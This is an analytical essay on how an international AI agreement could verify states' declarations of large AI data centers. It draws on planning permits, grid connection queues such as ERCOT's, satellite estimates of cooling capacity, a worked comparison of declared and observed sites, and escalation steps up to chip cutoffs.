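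Ireland is more open. Local authorities put planning applications online, usually with drawings, floor areas and an environmental report for large projects. Anyone, including people abroad, can comment within five weeks. Sites whose generators can burn fuel at a rate of 50 megawatts or more, enough for roughly 20 megawatts of electricity, also need an industrial emissions license with its own public file. UnGovr's *Data Center Data Sources* uses these planning and licensing records to document Irish data centers. The government can exempt projects for defense or security. EU law guarantees public access to environmental information in all member states, but the amount published online varies.

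Permits in the United Arab Emirates give foreigners little evidence of planned sites. Abu Dhabi's environment agency reviews studies for large projects but does not routinely publish the applications. Outsiders learned of the five-gigawatt AI campus planned there because governments and companies announced it in May 2025. If they had kept it quiet, no public planning register would have revealed it. State-linked companies are also building the campus, so the builder and regulator are less separate than in places where that separation produces public files.

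### How much notice permits give

| Country | Notice for a two-year build | Which large sites |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 to 2 years, less for fast builds | Probably most on private land |
| Ireland | 2 years or more | Nearly all except exempt state projects |
| China | 1 to 2 years if the records stay online | An unknown share of commercial sites |
| United Arab Emirates | Little or none | Few, if any |

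These estimates are judgments, because nobody has measured what share of sites permits reveal in advance. The US estimate rests on the need for generator permits and land-use approval, which few large private sites can avoid entirely. All seven Wisconsin projects became public while still pending, but journalists could not have counted any that stayed hidden. Worldwide, outsiders have probably found less than half of sites through permits, because Epoch AI's catalog covers less than half of working capacity even though it also draws on news and satellite images.

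Permits work best for checking countries that already disclose a lot. They would rarely reveal a secret project that a government had exempted from permit requirements, and any state could make its registers less accessible after joining an agreement. The parties could reduce the second problem by giving inspectors permanent access to all permit applications for data centers above the size limit, including those a state withholds from the public. Inspectors could then compare the date of each application with the date of the declaration, without relying on newspapers or local residents for the documents.

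## Grid connection requests as public evidence of planned sites

Developers often ask for power before they buy land, so a utility may learn of a planned data center a year or more before anyone files a building permit. If other governments could read every connection request, they would have some of the earliest evidence of undeclared sites. But most grid operators publish lists of planned power plants and only totals for data centers, and those totals include many projects that nobody will build.

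Five of the eight AI agreement proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would monitor power consumption to find hidden computing sites. A site consumes power only once it is running. Developers request grid connections years earlier, but these requests show only what they want to build.

### How a large load gets connected

A large load is a customer whose power demand is big enough to need its own grid study. In Texas the threshold is 75 megawatts at a single site. The procedure for connecting a large load differs between countries, but the usual steps are a request and a deposit, a study, an agreement, construction, and then power.

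The developer sends the local utility a request with a location, the most power it expects to need and a starting date. The developer also pays a fee or deposit for a study of the request. Texas law sets a minimum fee of $100,000 for large loads, which is trivial compared with the cost of a data center.

Engineers then simulate the grid with the new load on it. They check whether any line would overload, and whether the voltage would stay stable if a line failed or the data center suddenly switched to its own generators. They need a technical model of the site's electrical behavior to do this. ERCOT (2026), which operates most of the Texas grid, had reviewed 290 such models by August and found only about 18% acceptable at first.

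If the grid can supply the site, the developer and the utility sign an agreement that sets out how much power the site may take each year and who pays for new lines and substations. The developer usually also has to post financial security, such as a letter of credit. Texas currently requires $50,000 per megawatt, according to *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation by ERCOT's chief executive to the state senate. A 300-megawatt request would need $15 million.

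The utility then builds its part of the connection while the developer builds the data center. When both are ready, the grid operator approves the site to take power, and demand rises over months or years as the owner installs chips.

### Public lists for power plants and totals for data centers

Power plants go through a separate queue. Since 2003, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates most of the US transmission grid, has required operators to post a list of requests from large power plants. The list gives each plant's capacity, county, connection point, expected start date and status. The developer can stay anonymous until it signs a connection agreement. Data centers have no equivalent national list.

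| Grid | What outsiders can see about planned power plants | What outsiders can see about planned large loads |
|---|---|---|
| Texas (ERCOT) | Each project's county, fuel, capacity and status | Total power by stage and type of customer |
| Mid-Atlantic US (PJM) | Each project's location, fuel, capacity and status | Expected growth by utility area, and some single sites in transmission plans |
| Great Britain (NESO) | A register of named projects with connection contracts | Mainly totals |
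| Ireland (EirGrid) | Named plants with connection contracts | Mainly totals, with single sites in planning files |

ERCOT is mostly under state rather than federal jurisdiction, but it publishes a similar monthly report on power plants. At the end of June 2026, ERCOT (2026) counted 1,949 active requests from power plants, totaling about 463 gigawatts. For large loads, the only public record is a series of slides that give totals, according to lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, a website that turns the slides into a dataset. ERCOT is developing an online portal, but Vegas's earlier *ERCOT Update* (2026) describes it as a way for customers to see their own projects.

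Vegas reports about 474 gigawatts of large-load requests in Texas for June 2026, about 90% of it from data centers. That is about five and a half times the Texas grid's record demand of 85.5 gigawatts (ERCOT, 2026). In its April report, ERCOT (2026) broke down a slightly smaller total by stage.

| Stage in April 2026 | Gigawatts | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 | 72% |
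| Studies under review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Study requirements met | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to take power but not operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Operating | 5.9 | 1.3% |

The last figure is the sum of the highest demand ERCOT has ever recorded from each site. In June alone, approved sites reached a combined peak of about 4 gigawatts, or 44% of the 8.9 gigawatts they had permission to use.

Most data centers send their requests to local utilities, which report the growth they expect to PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. In early 2025, PJM forecast that peak demand would grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with about 30 gigawatts of that from data centers. One utility, Dominion in Virginia, reported about 47 gigawatts of data centers at some stage of contracting in September 2025. Signed electricity service agreements covered only about a fifth of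 that capacity.

PJM's transmission plans can reveal more than its forecasts do. When a utility needs a new substation for a customer, it usually presents the need at a public planning meeting. Dominion's slides often give the county, the requested date and the expected load, and state that the customer is a data center. Someone who read them all would find many individual sites, but usually not the companies behind them.

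In Great Britain, the regulator Ofgem reported that grid connection requests from large customers grew from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 gigawatts in June 2025. In early 2026 it counted about 140 proposed data centers with requests totaling roughly 50 gigawatts, more than the country's peak demand of about 45 gigawatts. These totals do not show how many projects will go ahead.

Ireland's figures are older and much smaller. In 2021 its regulator reported about 1.8 gigawatts of data centers with connection contracts and another 2 gigawatts of applications. The country's peak demand was about 5 gigawatts. Ireland has no public connection queue, but this matters less to a foreign observer because Irish planning files are open.

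### Why the totals overstate real plans

The Texas queue grew from 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 226 gigawatts in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. It more than doubled over the next seven months. Nobody could build nearly that fast. Henry's *Large Load Update* reports that by autumn 2025 the queue already included 80 projects that each expected to need more than a gigawatt. A year later, the world's largest known AI data center had only just passed one gigawatt.

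Duplicate requests are one reason that many requests never lead to a data center. A company that wants one data center may request power at several sites, from several utilities and in several states, and build wherever it gets power first. If every company made four requests for each data center it wanted, three quarters of the requests would lead to nothing, even though every company intended to build. Several developers competing for the same tenant may also each request power for a campus when the tenant needs only one.

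Other requests are speculative. A place in the queue can make land more valuable, so a landowner or broker may ask for power without having a customer or the money to build anything. Until recently, making such a request cost little. ERCOT's largest category, projects with no studies, includes those for which it has not yet received enough information to begin a review.

Real projects may also ask for more power than they will use, to leave room for later phases. The 44% figure for approved sites partly reflects this, although some of those sites are still installing equipment.

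The queue total can jump when one utility submits a batch of requests. In spring 2026, requests from Oncor, which serves the Dallas area, pushed it past 410 gigawatts, according to RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026). Projects leave the queue more slowly, and ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) records that some cancellations in February and early March reduced the total only slightly.

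According to ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026), ERCOT's forecasts imply that Texas must more than quadruple its energy production in six years, but the grid operator says they are wrong because of the large number of data center requests. A published total of this kind is almost useless for finding undeclared sites. It does not show where any site is, and an extra gigawatt from a secret project would be far smaller than the monthly changes in the queue.

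### What the new rules changed

Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025 to separate serious projects from the rest. According to Compute Law Blog, it covers new or expanded connections where the total load at one site exceeds 75 megawatts, and lets the state's Public Utility Commission choose a lower threshold if necessary. A developer must show that it controls the site, pay the study fee and disclose whether it is pursuing a similar request elsewhere in Texas. Developers do not have to disclose requests in other states or countries, so the law can expose only some duplicate requests.

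In June 2026 the commission also approved a plan for ERCOT to study requests in groups, starting with one called Batch Zero. Utilities and ERCOT used to handle requests one by one, which Texas RE's *Large Load Development* calls inadequate for the volume of requests. The Batch Zero study will give each project a yearly allocation of power for 2028 to 2032, and the results are due in April 2027.

Some projects in Batch Zero can qualify as "base load", which means ERCOT counts them as existing demand on the grid. Depending on how they qualify, their developers must declare that they have ordered equipment with long delivery times, have site approvals and a confirmed customer, and have signed binding contracts with builders. These declarations are much better evidence of a real project than a connection request. Signing the building contract is also close to the event that would best trigger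 a duty to declare a data center.

ERCOT can ask for the contracts, purchase orders and bank statements behind these declarations and inspect some sites. In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered it to check all data centers in the connection process before letting them proceed. Abbott asked regulators to examine ownership, expected power and water needs, cooling technology and plans for on-site generation, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. Most of these items would also appear in a declaration under an AI agreement.

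ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, is auditing about 300 projects, 90% of them data centers, and none of the large ones can connect before mid-December, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. ERCOT is due to file its findings on December 10, 2026. For a second report, it is also collecting information on data centers and cryptocurrency mines that have asked for 25 megawatts or more. Only a confidential version of that report will name the projects that fail to respond.

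The Texas reforms therefore give the grid operator much more information about each project but give the public little beyond better totals. When ERCOT decided in September which projects provisionally belonged in Batch Zero, it notified the utilities, according to the law firm Baker Botts (2026).

The federal proceeding began in October 2025, when Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider national rules for loads above 20 megawatts that connect directly to the transmission grid. The main terms of his proposal covered deposits, withdrawal penalties and the cost of grid upgrades, but not a public list of requests. Interconnection.fyi's *Amazon Goes Nuclear in ERCOT, Virginia Weighs Overhaul to Transmission Funding* reports that FERC has since issued a large-load order. The order's usefulness as a source of public evidence depends on whether it requires grid operators to list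 data centers as they list power plants. Even if it does, most of the Texas queue would remain outside FERC's rules.

### Estimating how many sites are real

Texas has published enough information to estimate roughly how many data centers above 100 megawatts will come out of its queue. In late July 2026, Vegas's presentation sorted 688 requests, totaling about 498 gigawatts, by whether they could enter Batch Zero. The table gives assumed chances that a site will be running by the end of 2032. Some base-load projects are already running.

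| Group | Requests | Gigawatts | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible as base load | 150 | 65 | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Eligible, but type undecided | 49 | 25 | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Eligible for a share of available power | 127 | 114 | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| No qualifying study or no technical model | 362 | 294 | 1% | 3% | 10% |

In the middle case, about 143 of the 688 requests lead to a working site. If 90% of those sites are data centers, as in the group ERCOT is auditing, and 85% of the data centers exceed 100 megawatts, that leaves about 110 sites. The low case gives about 70 and the high case about 180. If every request led to a working site, the same two adjustments would give about 525.

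ERCOT's short-term schedule suggests that 110 may be too low. In August, 17 data centers and cryptocurrency mines needed only ERCOT's final approval to connect in 2026, and another 23 large loads were candidates to connect in the first half of 2027. If Texas kept adding 40 large loads a year until the end of 2032, it would end up close to the high case. But at their full requested size, even the data centers in the middle case would need about 66 gigawatts, more than three quarters of the state's record demand, so many would have to be smaller than planned or produce their own electricity.

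A request is much more likely to be real once the developer has committed money. Of 1,000 requests like those in the last row, 30 are real in the middle case. Suppose developers would post financial security for 90% of the real requests but only 10% of the others. That would leave 27 real requests and 97 others, raising the chance that any one of them is real from 3% to 22%. If a signed agreement with construction contracts filters the remaining requests equally well, about 24 real requests and 10 others would be left, and the chance would rise to about 71%.

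The deposit may be a weaker filter than that. The security for a 300-megawatt site is less than 0.2% of what the site would cost with its servers, so a well-funded speculator could afford it. In Ohio, the utility AEP introduced much tougher terms in 2025. For up to 12 years, new data centers must pay for at least 85% of the power they request, even if they use less. Requests fell from more than 30 gigawatts to 13, so over 40% of the requested power stayed in the queue. If the deposit in the Texas example also left 42% of the unreal projects in the queue, a remaining request would have only a 6% chance of being real.

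A named request without a deposit is poor evidence that a country is hiding a data center. A request with a signed agreement and construction contracts would justify asking the government about the site if it had not been declared. But in Texas, outsiders rarely learn which requests have reached that stage unless the developer announces it.

### Sites that need no new connection

A data center that generates all its own power and never connects to the grid does not appear in a large-load queue. A site that connects later may appear in the queue only after its first buildings are running, and its request may cover only part of the power it uses.

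An on-site power plant can make a data center easier to find. If the plant also connects to the public grid, it joins the queue for power plants, where outsiders can see each project. According to ERCOT's *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* (2026), new generation at the same sites as large loads has risen markedly since late 2025. Interconnection.fyi's *Colocation in ERCOT Evolves, Virginia Fast Track, and More* (2026) counted about 14 gigawatts of power plant requests, nearly all gas, added in Texas in two weeks of summer 2026.

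An observer could compare queue entries for new power plants with land records and permits to find the data centers that some of these plants will serve. But many gas plants supply the grid in general, and power plant developers also file speculative requests. A new plant in the queue is therefore a reason to check the area, but it is not evidence that a data center is planned there.

Some data centers will share a site with an existing power plant. In Texas, Senate Bill 6 requires state approval for many of these arrangements, because a plant that serves a data center may no longer be available to everyone else in an emergency. The approval process can produce a public case file, which contains more detail about a single site than the grid connection queue does.

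Data centers that reuse an existing industrial grid connection are harder to detect. A company that buys a closed factory, an aluminum smelter or a cryptocurrency mine may also get the right to use its connection. It can then install AI chips without a new request, or ask only for an increase. Galaxy, a digital asset company, is converting its Helios cryptocurrency mine in West Texas into an AI data center for the cloud company CoreWeave. The site had permission to use 800 megawatts before the conversion. A queue that groups customers by type may still list such a site as a cryptocurrency mine.

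A government that wanted to hide a data center could close part of a state-owned smelter and use the power for chips. The meter readings and the connection agreement would stay the same, so connection records would give no warning.

### What an agreement could ask for

The parties to an AI agreement could require a public register of large-load requests, modeled on the US list for power plants. Each entry would show the power requested, the approximate location, the connection point, the planned start date and the stage of the project. The developer's name could stay secret until the developer signed an agreement with the utility, because publishing it too early could raise the price of the land or help a competitor.

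The Texas threshold of 75 megawatts is too high for this purpose. It applies to the whole site, including cooling and other overhead, so a site can have about 54 to 62 megawatts of computing equipment without a large-load request. A limit of 30 megawatts for computing equipment corresponds to a grid request of about 36 to 42 megawatts, so the register should start at about 35 megawatts. This would add a manageable number of projects. In April 2026, Texas had 157 requests between 25 and 75 megawatts from data centers and cryptocurrency mines, totaling less than 9 gigawatts.

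Grid connection requests could provide the annual summary of possible sites that would accompany the formal notices. Grid operators already collect this information, so the extra cost would be small. Once a project had both a signed connection agreement and a signed building contract, inspectors could check whether a declaration had followed within 14 days.

Inspectors should also receive some details that the public does not, including developers' names, technical studies and yearly power allocations. Each developer would have to tell inspectors about similar requests in any country in the agreement, so that they could remove duplicates that no single utility or state can see. Inspectors could then make much better estimates than the one for Texas and follow the few projects likely to go ahead.

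For the register to cover sites that need no new connection, owners would also have to report any plan to power computing through an existing connection above the limit, whatever the connection served before. They would also have to report on-site power plants above the limit that will supply a data center, even if the plants never connect to the grid.

A register would work best where utilities are separate from the government and could face penalties for leaving out a customer. In a country with one state-owned grid company, the government would control both the register and the declarations, and would leave a secret project out of both. The register would still make concealment somewhat harder, since the grid company's engineers would have to plan for a large load that was missing from official records.

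## Comparing declarations with satellite images and public records

Satellite images are the best public check on declarations from secretive countries. A government can exempt a secret project from permits and keep it out of a grid register, but it cannot easily stop satellites from photographing a large construction site, and other states can buy the images without its cooperation. However, the images show little about a building's purpose until late in construction.

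### What images show during construction

Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images in which each pixel covers a ten-meter square. Analysts can use them to date land clearing and new buildings. They need commercial images with pixels of about 50 centimeters to identify substations and generators, and 30 centimeters or less to count the fans on a cooling unit.

Commercial satellite images cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At the lowest price, one set of images covering the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia would cost about $18 million. Analysts therefore look for new construction in free images and buy detailed ones only for promising places.

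The table condenses the federation's eight stages of construction and adds signs that a site is running.

| Stage | What images show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing | Site boundary, roads, fenced yards | What the owner will build |
| Foundations | Size and number of buildings, sometimes the planned rows of equipment | Power and type of computing |
| Frame, roof and walls | Floor area and speed of construction | Whether the building is a data center, a factory or a warehouse |
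| Power equipment | Transformers, backup generators, gas turbines | How much power will go to AI chips |
| Cooling equipment | Type and number of units, number and size of fans | Type and number of chips |
| Operation | Moving fans, water vapor, parked cars | Who uses the chips, and for what |

Epoch AI distinguishes AI data centers from warehouses and factories by their combination of cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation. Builders install most of this equipment after the building's shell is up. Early images can therefore prove that a state has started a large project, but not that it is a data center. Substations are harder to recognize in some countries, such as China and the United Arab Emirates, where they may be indoors.

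The federation's report tests the method on two sites, including a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where few permits are public. Images from May 2024 showed only storage units and two fenced yards. In October the builder, Khazna, announced that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before the announcement supported this. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image from that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel still looked incomplete in August. Inspectors could check a declared construction schedule in the same way.

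The analyst already knew where the Ajman site was. The federation warns that searching for large data centers at unknown locations may not be feasible, because the buildings can look too generic. Epoch AI's researchers usually start from a tip. After The New York Times mentioned Amazon data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county, noticed freshly cleared land and matched the buildings to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites they had not known about, so researchers can evidently overlook large sites even in the United States.

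### How analysts estimate power from cooling

A data center needs enough cooling to remove the heat from all its chips, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power the chips can use. Epoch AI's analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and measure the fans. A statistical model based on hundreds of products converts these measurements into the heat each unit can remove. The power of the computing equipment is then:

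capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Suppose images show 100 chillers that can each remove 1.5 megawatts of heat, and the overhead is 1.2. The computing equipment could then draw 125 megawatts. Epoch AI's usual margin of error is a factor of 1.4, so the likely range is about 89 to 175 megawatts.

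Estimating computing capacity adds more error. If Epoch AI does not know which chips a site has, it infers them from the owner's recent purchases, assuming that chips come into use about three months after their sale. 125 megawatts would support about 154,000 H100-equivalents with chips as efficient as those at Stargate Abilene, but only about 60,000 with the Huawei chips at a site in Horinger, China.

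Analysts can make larger mistakes if they misidentify the cooling equipment. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and estimated its power use at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

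The federation gives no general error rate. For the other site it covers, Colossus 1 in Memphis, it reports that Epoch AI's method gives an estimate of roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published capacity of 300. It also cites the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in 2024 that images are of limited use for tracking computing power because they do not show the number or type of chips. Heim and Pilz are right about chips, but if an agreement sets its size limit in megawatts, the power estimate is all that is needed to decide whether a state should have declared a site.

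Estimates of cooling capacity from satellite images are precise enough to expose large exaggerations. Tom's Hardware reported that images of Colossus 2 suggested only 350 megawatts of cooling when xAI was claiming a gigawatt. Such estimates would expose a large understatement equally well, such as a state declaring 100 megawatts and installing cooling for 350.

### How many sites the public catalog covers

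In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten reported that Epoch AI's catalog covered about 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It now covers a much larger share.

| Date | Sites in the catalog | Estimated share of the world's AI computing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13, all in the United States | About 15% |
| July 2026 | More than 60 | About 27% |
| September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
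| December 2026 | 99 | 46% (90% interval: 30% to 79%) |

The July figures come from Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026), and the others from Epoch AI. Koopmanschap and Barten's 15% matches the catalog's share at its launch in November 2025. That share was of computing capacity, so they probably applied an older figure to the number of chips.

By contrast, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the chips, or 78%, to an owner. Owners are easier to trace than locations because five American companies held 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. But a company may keep its chips in dozens of places, some of them abroad. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also leaves out chips smuggled into China and groups Chinese buyers together. Ownership records are therefore least informative about China, one of the countries an agreement would most need to cover.

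A catalog that covers less than half of all computing capacity can still include nearly all the largest sites. Epoch AI prioritizes large sites in its catalog and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It acknowledges that many data centers below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant share of AI computing.

A rough calculation supports this explanation. The 99 sites have 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. If they represent 46% of the world's total and the other sites are equally efficient, the catalog is missing about 18 gigawatts, or about 370 sites of 50 megawatts each. That many could exist, since Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts.

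However, 61 undiscovered sites of 300 megawatts would produce the same coverage figure. In *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch AI says it believes its data include most of the sites that have set or will set a size record from 2024 to 2028. This is probably true for the United States, where projects of that size attract reporters, lenders and lawsuits. Nobody can test it for secretive countries, because that would require a complete list of their sites.

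### How small a site observers can find

Koopmanschap and Barten's detection limit of roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts, is based on cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100 chips needs cooling towers or large chillers, although its building may cover only about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of US commercial buildings below about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a small building with one stands out. A site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets. One with 100 chips needs only packaged air conditioners, which 43% of US commercial buildings have.

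Electricity records are a weaker clue. A utility can see a constant load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining power records with images, since a building that looks ordinary may use an unusual amount of electricity. Outsiders need the utility's cooperation to get these records.

The 10-megawatt limit is based on one study, Joshua Clymer's test of an image classifier, which is weak evidence for the exact figure. The classifier missed four sites, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, and the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true limit could be well below 10. Koopmanschap and Barten add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than researchers who rely on open sources can.

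Recognizing a data center in a chosen image is easier than finding one by searching a whole country. Suppose a country has 50,000 large industrial buildings, of which 40 are AI data centers, and a program finds all 40 but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Analysts would have to check about 500 false alarms to find the 40 real sites.

The 10-megawatt limit becomes less useful as chips improve, because observers can estimate a building's power from its cooling but not its computing capacity. Ten megawatts supports about 12,000 H100-equivalents at Abilene's efficiency, and would support 30,000 at the efficiency Epoch AI projects for the Stargate site in Shackelford County. Even if observers are as good at finding buildings in 2028 as they are now, they could overlook more than twice as much computing capacity in each building they miss.

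All these figures assume that the owner is not trying to hide the site. A government can reduce a site's visible signs, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think hiding one that large would be difficult. A 30-megawatt site with today's chips has about 37,000 H100-equivalents. Outsiders could therefore usually see an undeclared site at the suggested size limit if its owner built it normally, but they could not count on finding one that a government had hidden.

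### Huawei's data center at Horinger

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), which Epoch AI published in November, describes a site in Inner Mongolia, where outsiders have far fewer permit and grid records than in Texas. The site has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Four buildings in the western and southern zones have dense cooling equipment on their roofs. The northern zone has so little cooling equipment that its buildings probably do not contain powerful AI chips.

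Cottier and Bye estimate from the cooling that the four buildings could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives a current figure of 170 megawatts. Most of the difference comes from a report that equipment fills about 76% of the rack space in the area, which would reduce the estimate to 217 megawatts. The rest comes from the fourth building, which Epoch AI expects to start running in December 2026.

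The analysts used three signs to help decide which buildings were running. Water vapor hung above some cooling towers. Some fans had colored "ghosts", which appear when a fan moves while the satellite is taking the picture. At one building, cars were parked outside.

Images could not show which chips Huawei had installed, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from Huawei's sales. They estimate that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. If they had assumed chips as efficient as Abilene's, they would have estimated 210,000 H100-equivalents from 170 megawatts, well above the interval. A declaration that named the chips would remove much of this uncertainty, if inspectors could check it.

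Besides satellite images, the study used company documents, a groundbreaking ceremony, and a local government notice from September 2026 that the fourth building was complete. Because China had not hidden the site, the study is good evidence that outsiders can measure a known site in China, but much weaker evidence that they could find a secret one.

Horinger also shows how late the purpose of a site becomes visible. When workers began clearing land for all three zones in October 2023, nothing in the images distinguished the future AI zones from the northern zone. Epoch AI's timeline first records a finished building in February 2025, less than four months before it was running. An observer who waited for distinctive cooling equipment might have had only that much warning, while a declaration at land clearing would have given 20 months.

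Cottier and Bye put the computing capacity of Colossus 2, which SpaceX has owned since it acquired xAI, at about 14 times Horinger's. Epoch AI's newest figures for Colossus 2 are higher, at 1,246 megawatts and 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, or about 18 times Horinger's computing capacity. That makes it the largest known site by power as well, ahead of New Carlisle.

### Eight declared sites and eleven in public evidence

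Suppose a state declares eight planned AI data centers, and outside analysts list eleven using satellite images, permits, grid records and news reports. The agreement requires notice of sites with at least 30 megawatts of computing equipment within 14 days of the first binding contract, construction permit or land clearing.

Analysts should match the two lists by location before comparing the totals. Suppose a state declares eight sites and the analysts find eleven. The totals differ by three, but if only seven sites appear on both lists, the analysts have missed one declared site and found four that have no declaration.

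| Undeclared site | Public evidence | Likely explanation | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Halls 4 kilometers from a declared campus, under another company's name | Part of the declared campus | The boundary map and land records |
| B | Cooling for an estimated 34 MW of computing equipment | Below the size limit | The equipment list or a power meter |
| C | A zoning application and a grid request, but no cleared land | A project that may never go ahead | The date of any building contract |
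| D | Foundations for four large halls and a 250 MW substation | Unclear | The government's answer, then a visit |

The discrepancy at site A may come from how the buildings were counted, since buildings this close together count as one data center if they share an owner or operator. The usual error in power estimates gives a range of 24 to 48 megawatts for site B, so the analysts cannot tell whether the state had to declare it. The state does not yet have to give notice of site C.

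There could still be an innocent explanation for site D. It might be a battery factory, or the state might have listed it as an expansion of a data center that is already running. The notice might be on its way, or a private developer might have failed to tell the ministry that sends the declarations. If site D is a data center without AI chips, though, the state should still have declared it, because the size limit is in megawatts.

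The other states should begin with a confidential question and attach a commercial satellite image to avoid revealing what their intelligence services know. They should ask who controls the land, what the buildings are for, when the owner signed the first construction contract, and how much power and cooling the owner has ordered. They should also ask for the contract and the permit, because dated documents are harder to invent than an explanation. If the government replies that a developer forgot to report the project, the parties could accept a late notice without penalty the first time.

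The overlap between the lists also gives a rough idea of how many sites both have missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. Suppose A turns out to belong to a declared campus, B is too small, C is not yet due and D is a real AI data center. Each list then has eight relevant sites, and seven are on both. The estimated total is 8 × 8 ÷ 7, or about 9.1, compared with nine sites on the two lists together. But the method assumes that a site missing from one list is no more likely to be missing from the other. A government that leaves a site out of its declaration will probably also hide it from analysts, so the true total could be higher.

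### Requesting a visit

If the state gives no answer about site D, or an unconvincing one, the inspecting body should request a visit while the foundations are still open. Inspectors could check whether the floor plan has rows for computer racks or bases for heavy machinery, and whether the power and cooling fit the stated purpose. The state could cover equipment unrelated to computing.

Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a place because someone suspects a violation. An AI agreement could keep these from becoming as rare as the IAEA's special inspections by letting the inspecting body make a fixed number of visits a year without giving a reason. Requesting a visit would then be less of an accusation, and the body could also check doubtful cases such as site B.

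The agreement should also set short deadlines. If the state had seven days to answer and another 14 to admit inspectors, and the parties then had 14 to decide on a response, the procedure would take five weeks, about a seventh of the eight months it took to open the first part of Colossus 2.

### If the state refuses

A refusal does not prove that site D is an AI data center, because the state may be protecting an unrelated military project or objecting to inspections in general. But if the agreement gives inspectors a right to visit, the refusal is itself a breach, and the other parties can respond to it.

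They could begin by ordering frequent images of the site and asking their intelligence agencies to look for chip deliveries. If the images showed cooling equipment arriving, the factory explanation would become much less likely. These measures are cheap, but they do not stop construction.

The best next step would be to withhold AI chips, first from the companies involved in site D and then from the whole state. The other parties could resume deliveries as soon as inspectors had visited. Withholding chips would put little pressure on a state that makes its own or has enough in storage. The parties could restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, transformers and turbines to such a state, though it might have bought what it needed before the dispute began.

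If the state still refused, other governments would be left with widening sanctions, suspending their own obligations, or, at the extreme, launching the cyber and military attacks that some proposals mention. Each option would be more dangerous than the last, and suspending obligations could end the agreement over a single building. Governments should be much surer of the site's purpose before taking any of these steps than before stopping a chip shipment.

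Even clear evidence does not guarantee a response, as Iran's publicly announced but undeclared reactors show. The parties should therefore agree in advance that chip deliveries stop automatically if a state refuses a visit, unless a majority votes to continue them. The suspected state would then need majority support to keep its supply, and could not veto the cutoff.
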